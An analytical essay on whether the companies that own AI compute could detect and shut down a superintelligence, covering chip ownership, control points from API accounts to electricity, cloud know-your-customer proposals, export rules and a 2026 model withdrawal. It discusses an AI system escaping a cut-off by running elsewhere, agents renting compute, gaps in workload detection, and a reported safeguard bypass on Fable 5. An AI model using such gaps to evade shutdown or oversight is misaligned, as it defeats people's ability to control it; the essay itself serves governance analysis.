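Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most also make progress. For example, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford such a program, while companies that still spent $1,000 could train a better one.

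Large developers therefore tend to reach new abilities first and keep their lead as those abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders have usually increased their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. They can also keep their best methods secret. But the lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling where more compute makes little practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute now gains almost nothing at that task.

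Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, whose abilities are roughly fixed, so the access effect steadily lowers the compute needed to reach it. The performance effect does not raise that minimum, but it means the largest operators could probably run something stronger still. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these operators could use their advantage for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker systems exploit them. But in some fields, perhaps including biology, attack may be much easier than defence, and a lead would then offer little protection.

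Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. For image classification, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, Pilz and colleagues cited early results that put the halving time at 10 to 25 months. The finished study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated about eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Moonshot AI claims that its K3 model converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its K2 model, released a year earlier, which would imply a halving time of about nine months.

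Small developers may have gained much less from better algorithms than these averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models without some of the main inventions of the previous decade, and could explain only a small part of the progress that earlier studies had measured. Much of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use and whose advantage grows with compute. If they are right, the access effect is weaker for small developers.

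For 9,600 chips to do in 72 days what now takes 200,000, the compute required would have to fall by a factor of about 21, or 4.4 halvings. With no improvement in chips, that would take about two years if the compute required halved every five months, three years if it halved every eight months, and nine years if it halved every 25. Most of these estimates of halving time come from a period when people did nearly all the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That estimate does not measure algorithmic efficiency, but if efficiency also improved twice as fast, the three years would become about 18 months.

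## Who owns the computing power

Sixteen data-centre chips can run a copy of Kimi K3, but training a leading model takes about 200,000 chips working together. So the argument's second premise, that a few operators hold the computing power a superintelligence would need, can be true for training a superintelligence but not for running one.

### Shares of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to perform the same number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Most of that was in TPUs, which Google designs. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together owned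 just over 5%.

If 5 million is a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the shares work out roughly as follows:

Five American companies: 71%, or 14.2 million  
Chinese companies: just over 5%, or 1.1 million  
Everyone else: about 24%, or 4.7 million

Epoch AI derives these figures from chip makers' sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates, so they are approximate. Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. *AI Chip Owners* explains that a company may share a data centre with outside investors, as Meta will at its planned Hyperion site, or pledge it as security for a loan. Chips can take weeks or months to start working after delivery. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory often limits how many agents a group of chips can serve.

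The figures are also nearly a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google's share may have risen as a result, but Anthropic was planning to buy TPUs in 2026, so Google may not own them all.

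Shares of the general cloud market are a poor substitute for these figures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of that market, according to a 2025 Omdia estimate that Carpinelli and colleagues cite. But the market includes conventional services such as web hosting and databases, which probably still bring in most of the three companies' cloud revenue. It also leaves out Meta, which owns a great many AI chips but has no cloud business.

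### Do the United States and China hold 90%?

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), places 90% of the compute for frontier AI in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat the figure but write that the two countries "control" this compute, which is a different claim from saying it is located there. CNAS took the number from Epoch AI, whose data on large AI computing clusters showed that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's total performance and China had 15%.

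A newer estimate puts the combined share of the United States and China lower, at about 82%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. It found that 72% of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two estimates use methods too different to show that the combined share has fallen.

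Both methods could miss Chinese chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in the cluster data as lower bounds because little is public about the country's data centres. Smugglers also move chips into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ownership figures for Chinese companies exclude these chips, and adding the central estimate would raise the Chinese share from just over 5% to roughly 9%. Trade records appear to be far from complete, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

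*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites Oxford researchers who found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The researchers grouped data centres by who runs them, wherever they are, so an American company's site in Ireland counts as American. This figure is more relevant to shutting a system down than the CNAS figure, because the company that runs a site is the one that can switch it off. But it is a share of data centres rather than computing power, and it leaves out those that companies use only for their own work.

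About four-fifths is therefore a safer estimate than 90% for the share of AI compute in the two countries. This share indicates which governments could give orders to the owners, but not how many owners there are.

### The largest sites

Few sites have enough chips to train a leading model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

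These sites are much larger than the best-documented large Chinese one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. A training run that took 200,000 chips 72 days would take about six months at Horinger, and about 12 days at Colossus 2 if connecting so many chips caused no loss of speed. Huawei could therefore train a model at the 2025 frontier, but much more slowly than its American rivals.

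Horinger cost about $6.4 billion to build. Many governments and large companies could afford that, but few could keep up with the leaders' spending. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) estimated in June that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of the country's GDP. It put worldwide spending by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion.

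The second premise is therefore well supported for frontier training. A few companies own most of the compute and are adding to it faster than almost anyone else could.

### Labs that own and labs that rent

The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs used at the end of 2025:

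| Lab | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 30% of the 20 million in existence. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that their combined share is probably under half of the compute in operation. The rest is used for things like search, advertising and other cloud customers' software. A large owner could therefore give a lab far more compute by diverting it from these uses.

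Google is in the strongest position to give its AI lab more computing power, because it needs no other company's permission. The lab used about a third of the computing power that Google owned. If Google built a superintelligence, Google could both stop the model and withdraw the machines it ran on, but if Google refused, there might be no separate operator to step in.

Ownership is less clear at the other two. Meta owns an enormous number of chips but has signed contracts to rent more from Google and from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider. Before SpaceX acquired it, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was the only independent lab that owned most of the compute it used. Outside investors share ownership of some of its data centres, and SpaceX now rents computing capacity to competitors Anthropic and Google.

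OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. In 2025 it used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve customers. If one supplier withdrew, OpenAI could maintain either one for a while by cutting back on the other.

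Some suppliers also have a financial interest in the labs. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and secured a claim on roughly 49% of the future profits of OpenAI's commercial arm. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. If one of these suppliers shut down the best model of a lab it had invested in, it would lose money both as a supplier and as an investor.

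Epoch AI identifies the main suppliers but not how long their contracts last or whether any are exclusive. Both affect how easily a lab could move its work. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has a 90-day notice clause, which might let SpaceX end the relationship lawfully but would give a superintelligence three months' warning. To stop the system at once, SpaceX would have to use whatever emergency powers the contract contained or breach the contract.

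### What several suppliers change

If one supplier provided half of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents and withdrew them all, Anthropic would still have about 600,000. Those could run more than 37,000 copies of its best model if each copy needed 16 chips, as a copy of K3 does. Anthropic might have to postpone training and turn customers away, but no single cloud provider could stop the model from running.

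Replacing the lost half could take a long time. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) links to an analysis by James Sanders, Janet Egan and Rory Madigan, who call chip production a "binding constraint" on how fast companies can add AI compute in 2026. A lab can probably order 16 chips from another cloud provider, but it can't simply order hundreds of thousands. Having several suppliers therefore protects a lab well against losing its model, but much less well against losing its place at the frontier.

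The lab can still stop its own model everywhere, but without the lab, every supplier would have to act, and each would need to know which of its machines were running the model. The suppliers might not own those machines. Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud providers and rents it out again, so a lab may have a contract with one company while its model runs on another company's chips.

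Labs also share suppliers. Google provides compute to its own lab, to Anthropic and to Meta, so a decision by Google could affect three of the five leading labs at once. CoreWeave rents capacity to both OpenAI and Meta. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that customers may have several models to choose from even when one cloud provider runs them all. Counting labs therefore overstates how widely control over compute is spread, at least at the frontier.

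### Compute outside the large companies

Owners other than the five largest American ones and Chinese companies hold about 24% of the world's AI compute. SpaceXAI accounts for roughly three percentage points of that, if it owned about as much as it used. This leaves around a fifth of the world total, or 4 million H100-equivalents, for smaller clouds, states, universities and other firms. The estimate is rough because it is what remains after subtracting several other estimates.

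Much of this compute is not independent of the leading labs. CoreWeave, which has about 850 megawatts of capacity according to Epoch AI, is in this group, but OpenAI is one of its main customers. The group probably also includes many of the chips smuggled to China, since the manufacturers first sold them to someone else. Nobody has a sound estimate of how much universities or ordinary firms own, and Epoch AI says it has no complete breakdown. Second-hand chips are even harder to count, because estimates based on manufacturers' sales tend to count a chip as its first buyer's after that buyer has sold it.

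Even one per cent of the 4 million H100-equivalents would be enough to run a system like K3. That is 40,000, about four times the 9,600 chips that could run 30,000 slow agents. Many of these chips have less memory than an H200, so each copy would need more of them, and their owners are already using them for other things. Even so, the second premise is false for running a model of this size. Thousands of organisations could own enough chips for one copy, and no list of them exists.

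Some of these owners have far more computing power than one copy would need. Mistral, a French AI company, started up a system of 13,800 recent Nvidia chips in 2026, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an investment firm publishes. HUMAIN, a company backed by the Saudi state, plans to have up to 600,000 chips. But announced chips are often not yet installed. Of the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips that the index tracks, under 5% were in place and about 80% had only been announced.

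Universities and other public bodies own a shrinking share of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Many public projects are small. A French national computing centre added 112 AMD chips for researchers for €25 million. The University of Cape Town is setting up a system for African universities with a grant of about $4.2 million, and expects about 100 users in the first year. These systems might be able to run an open-weight model, but they are too small to train a frontier model.

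### State projects and American suppliers

Governments have responded to this concentration by paying for their own AI projects, which they often call "sovereign AI". CNAS counted 184 of these projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, and 59% involved data centres, supercomputers or other infrastructure. But the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's total is rarely more than a few hundred million dollars.

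More than three-fifths of these projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country which builds data centres to avoid American clouds merely shifts its exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

A company's power to shut down a model, however, depends greatly on whether it operates the chips or only supplies them. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and CNAS lists Oracle as its operator. Oracle could in principle stop a model there today. If Abu Dhabi operated the chips itself, it would no longer depend on a cloud provider to keep a model running. Nvidia could still limit its growth by refusing to sell it more, but the chips it already had would normally keep working.

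South Korea shows what an owner on that scale can train. SK Telecom, a phone company, bought its own H200s for A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters that it developed for a government programme. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 chips at first and 1,536 later. The model uses 33 billion parameters per token and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so at six operations per token for each parameter:

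6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 1/250 of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations assumed for a leading model. CNAS judges that every state-backed model built from scratch is far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. An organisation with 1,500 chips can therefore develop a model without a large operator's permission, but with current methods that model will not be among the best.

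### If the lab is not commercial

The argument is about a commercial lab, but a state might build a superintelligence, or take over a company that had built one. If a state built one in its own data centres, the system would still depend on its operator, but that would be the state, and no company could stop it by withdrawing machines. The premises about how much compute the system needs and whether it could find more elsewhere would be no stronger or weaker. The premises about seeing what it does and stopping it in time would now apply to officials, who might answer to a military command rather than to customers and shareholders.

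The boundary between company and state is especially hard to draw in China. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers companies based in mainland China, but Epoch AI warns that this does not mean the Chinese government owns their compute. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, but whether it could refuse a government order to keep a system running there depends on political power, which can't be determined by counting chips.

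Taking over a lab would not move its models to other computers. If the American government nationalised OpenAI, Oracle would still own the chips at Abilene, and Crusoe would still operate the building. The government would need those companies to cooperate, or would have to compel them. It may be able to get what it wants without owning anything, as its licensing order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. After a takeover, the system would still depend on the machines, but the lab's managers could no longer decide alone whether to shut it down. If officials also copied the weights to government computers, the lab could stop only the copies it still ran.

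Publishing the weights would change far more, because thousands of owners could then run copies of a system the size of K3. Neither the lab nor the five largest owners of compute could stop them all. The large owners could still limit the system's growth by refusing to train a more capable successor or to host millions of copies. But they would have to recognise the purpose of such requests, and every large owner with enough chips would have to refuse.

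## What operators can see and shut off

The argument's third premise is that the companies that keep an AI system running can see what it is doing and shut it off. Few of them can do both well. A lab can read what its model writes and shut off just that model, while a power company can shut off every machine in a building but knows only how much electricity they use.

### The control points

The table is ordered from the customer's account to the power supply. A tenancy is everything one customer rents from a cloud provider. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from when someone decides to act.

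| Control point | Who holds it | What they can see | What they can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API account | The lab, or a cloud provider that resells the model | The customer's identity, requests and answers | One answer or one customer | Seconds to minutes |
| Model service | The lab | Which models are running and what they write | One model, in every copy the lab knows about | Minutes for one group of servers, days for a large family of models |
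| Cloud tenancy | The cloud provider | The customer's identity, chips, hours, network traffic and power use | Everything the customer runs with that provider | Minutes |
| Chips | The owner of the servers | How hard each chip and its memory are working | Whatever is running on chosen machines | Minutes |
| Network | The data-centre owner and network companies | How much data enters and leaves | Contact between the site and the outside world | Minutes at the site, longer elsewhere |
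| Electricity | The data-centre owner and the utility | How much power the site draws | Everything in the building | Minutes at the site, much longer through the utility |

A lab has its most precise control at the account level, where it can block a single answer, limit a customer's use of the model or close the account. These controls can also block legitimate work. Commercial models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its own servers. Closing accounts also doesn't stop a model that the lab runs for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own tests, so there was no customer account to close.

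A lab can stop any model it runs, including internal ones, by shutting down the software that serves it. Anthropic used this control in June 2026 to withdraw two models from all its customers. Finding every copy is difficult, and OpenAI at first missed one version of its research model.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer but usually can't pick out one of the customer's models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated closing an account as highly feasible, because providers control the hardware and already do this widely. It judged that providers could not yet stop one model without looking directly at the customer's code or data. If Google wanted to stop a single Anthropic model on machines that Anthropic rented, it would therefore have to ask Anthropic which machines to stop, or shut down everything Anthropic ran there. On Vertex AI, where Google offers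 Claude to its own customers, it could presumably withdraw just one model.

The owner of a server can switch it off, but the company that made its chips normally cannot. A manufacturer has most of its influence before the sale. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia would refuse to sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

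Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would keep the agents inside from acting on other companies' computers, but the model could keep running. Cutting the electricity would stop the model too, but the weights would remain in storage, and someone could restart it when the power returned. Data centres usually have batteries and generators, so the site's owner can cut power to the machines faster than the utility can. A government order to the utility would be slower still, as Colgan and colleagues concluded.

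Using the lower control points requires less knowledge of the model, so they are useful when the lab can't find every copy. It also interrupts more of other people's work. A shutdown at Abilene would mostly affect OpenAI, but one at a shared data centre could take bank and hospital systems offline.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Governments know about the most capable AI systems mainly from what the labs tell them. Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers, the companies that supply large amounts of computing power, act as intermediaries between labs and regulators, with four roles. Companies in other industries already do this. Airlines check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding, and banks keep records and try to block illegal payments.

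As *securers*, providers protect models and their weights from theft. They guard the buildings, run firewalls and keep different customers' work apart, while each customer protects its own accounts and software. Heim and colleagues thought that good practice by both sides would stop most opportunistic attackers but was "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. This role may matter most to the question of dependence, because a lab can't shut off a stolen copy of its weights.

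As *record keepers*, providers log who rented which machines and for how long, which they already do to bill customers and detect fraud. Governments could use the totals to track how AI computing is growing, and investigators could use individual records to trace a harmful system to the company that paid for it.

As *verifiers*, providers check what their customers claim. If the law required developers to notify the government before a very large training run, a provider could compare the computing power a developer actually used with what it had declared. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

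As *enforcers*, providers refuse, slow down or stop a customer's work. A provider might withhold chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government, or give a suspicious job less computing power while staff investigated. Heim and colleagues also give the example of disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. For now, though, a provider would usually have to cut off the customer entirely.

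The four roles also apply to companies that use their own machines, because otherwise Google or Meta could avoid the checks by calling its AI lab an internal user. But a company that verifies itself gives a regulator little independent evidence, so the proposal is most useful when the lab and the provider are different companies, as they are for most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A government that wanted the same assurance about Google would probably need its own inspectors.

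### Recognising a job from outside

Even without reading a customer's code or data, a provider knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues call the resulting estimate compute accounting. If a customer rents 9,600 chips for 72 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is:

9,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This is roughly the most the customer could have done. The bill would be the same whether the customer had trained one large model, trained several small ones or run 30,000 slow agents.

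A provider can distinguish training a model from serving one to customers by looking at how the machines behave, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. They expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the servers and little traffic to the internet, whereas a model that serves customers has to exchange data with them. The six commercial providers they interviewed often collected such measurements already, to improve their services.

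Software can make the distinction fairly well under test conditions. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs told apart AI jobs built on ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Researchers have reached similar accuracy with other kinds of computing, sometimes using only measurements of electricity use. But in most of these studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and real customers' work varies much more.

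An accuracy of 95% might also be too low in practice. Suppose that a provider checks 10,000 jobs, that ten of them are leading training runs, and that the program is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs:

Training runs flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5  
Other jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about one alert in 54 would be correct. Providers can raise that share by excluding customers with too few chips for a leading training run, which would remove most of the 9,990. Heim and colleagues recommend starting with this filter, then asking each remaining customer what the chips are for and using the software to check the answer. Staff would investigate the doubtful cases.

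### Know your customer

Banks must establish who their customers are under "know your customer" rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power. The duty would apply once a customer's total computing use reached a threshold, initially the number of operations used to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The government would regularly revise the threshold as training methods and risks changed.

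With a round threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the same speed per chip, the limit is about 7 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the limit. A customer with 9,600 chips would trigger these after 15 and 24 days and reach the threshold after 30. The provider would usually know much earlier, because customers who want thousands of chips have to negotiate for them. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end the customer's access.

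The provider would record the company's name, legal status, directors and tax number, and who ultimately owns or controls it. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for, then watch for use that didn't fit, such as signs of training from a customer who had said it would only run a model. Providers would compare information to catch customers trying to avoid the checks, although American competition law might limit what they could share.

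The provider would keep most of this to itself and report a customer to the US government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. Possible grounds for a report include sanctions, unclear funding and a request for much more computing power than the best current models use. An attempt to train a superintelligence might well involve a request of that size.

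Egan and Heim briefly consider that an AI agent might try to rent computers for itself, and they want providers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity stands behind each account. The scheme's threshold greatly weakens this protection, because a customer running one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 chips would take about 50 years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

Banking also shows that a reporting duty may do little by itself. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. A cloud regulator would face the added problem of knowing much less about the technology than the companies it supervised.

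### From proposals to rules

Parts of these proposals briefly became American policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed the identity checks in early 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to American customers, who include most of the leading labs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although he had already ordered the department in his first term to require identity checks on cloud customers as a defence against hacking.

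The newest customer checks come from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently still lawfully rent the same chips in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. To close this gap, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

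Under the rule, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work are counted together towards this limit.

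Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. A data centre that starts such a service later needs permission even for chips it already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already provide one have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

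The rule's legal basis is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bureau now maintains that its rules have prohibited these services since 2023. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls the bureau's claims about earlier services "contestable".

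The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A later administration or a court could therefore undo it fairly soon.

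The announcement, whose title includes the words "super intelligence", concerns a rule about customers' nationality, so the rule would not cover an American lab running a superintelligence on American machines for its own use. But the rule does show that a government can make chip suppliers and data centres around the world check who is using their machines. It measures the computing power available to a customer rather than the operations used in training, so it also counts chips that only run a model.

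Congress has also considered requiring location checks for exported advanced chips, in the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. These checks could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip, but not what the chip was computing.

### What providers cannot tell

Providers can see the size of a job much better than its purpose. A customer using 9,600 chips would get the same bill for designing medicines as for planning an attack, and the traffic and power use might differ little. The new export rule has the same problem, because it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Anyone relying on the exemption has to file a notice with the bureau.

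The lab can often supply the information the provider lacks, and if the lab asks for a shutdown, the provider only needs to know which machines to stop. This answers the objection as long as the lab recognises the danger and wants to act. Otherwise, the provider has to decide with little evidence of its own whether to trust the lab or shut down all of the lab's work.

A provider could learn more by inspecting the work directly, but customers have good reasons to object. Hospitals have to protect patients' records, and Anthropic rents machines from Google and SpaceX, which build competing models. Some providers offer confidential computing, which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see customers' data. Egan and Heim expected that demands for access would provoke a backlash, and compared the issue to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple.

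They answer that the scheme needs no such access, because company records establish identity and billing records show total use. That is convincing for a scheme that counts operations, but it doesn't help a provider that needs to know whether a model is misbehaving. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually help by letting a customer prove particular facts, such as which model it is running, without revealing anything else. They caution that this would take further technical work.

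Inference is harder to detect than a large training run, which needs many connected chips for weeks. Egan and Heim focused on training and left large-scale inference for later work. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large-scale inference, where the amount of computing roughly indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. But serious harm may not require large-scale inference. The 224 chips estimated earlier for the agents that attacked Hugging Face are less than a third of the export rule's limit, and they would take about three and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

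This matters less for a model that runs only on the lab's own service, because the lab can see the inference directly. It matters a great deal once someone else has the weights, because the cloud provider may then be the only company able to notice the copy, and it has no good way of recognising a small one. So the third premise is much stronger for growth dependence than for running dependence outside the lab.

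### Where the powers stop

A government can give orders only to companies within its jurisdiction. Egan and Heim worried that strict American rules would push some customers towards providers in countries with weaker ones. They recommended an international body for AI computing, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them.

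Without such a body, the United States can still use its position as a supplier. The November rule extends American authority to foreign data centres on the grounds that they use chips covered by American export law. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

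Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. If the Commission did so, the lab would lose European customers but could keep running the model in the United States.

American export controls work best on countries and companies that expect to buy more chips. A data centre that already had enough chips, in a country willing to defy the United States, could keep running a model until its operator or government stopped it.

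## Whether operators would act in time

The argument's fourth premise is that operators would use their powers before it was too late. They have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, and carry out the cut-off. Together, these steps must take less time than the system needs to make the cut-off useless, by doing irreversible harm or by getting itself running somewhere else:

time to notice + time to decide + time to cut off < time until a cut-off is useless

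The time an operator has to act runs from when the system first does something dangerous. A lab can usually stop a model within minutes or days of deciding to, but it must first notice the problem and agree on what to do. Suppose that a system would need ten days to set itself up on other machines. If staff took eight days to notice the problem and three more to agree on a response, the operator would be too late even if it could shut the system down within minutes.

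Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need, but the events of 2026 provide some measurements of how long operators take to act, at least for today's companies and models.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

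Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way around some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day.

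Amazon's part in this is fairly well established. Anthropic writes that the government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report. The account of Jassy's calls comes from unnamed people, but two of them spoke to Fortune, and another told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Amazon would not discuss the details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* summarises an Axios report that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials. Amazon's aim is less clear. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model, and Jassy may not have expected officials to respond as they did.

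On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic argued the flaw was minor and declined for hours to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused", according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models.

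Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The model responded at 9:57 pm. At 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error recommending an older model. The government had given Anthropic 90 minutes. If that period began with the order, as The Decoder reports, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours. Herrera and Nolan, however, place the deadline before the order.

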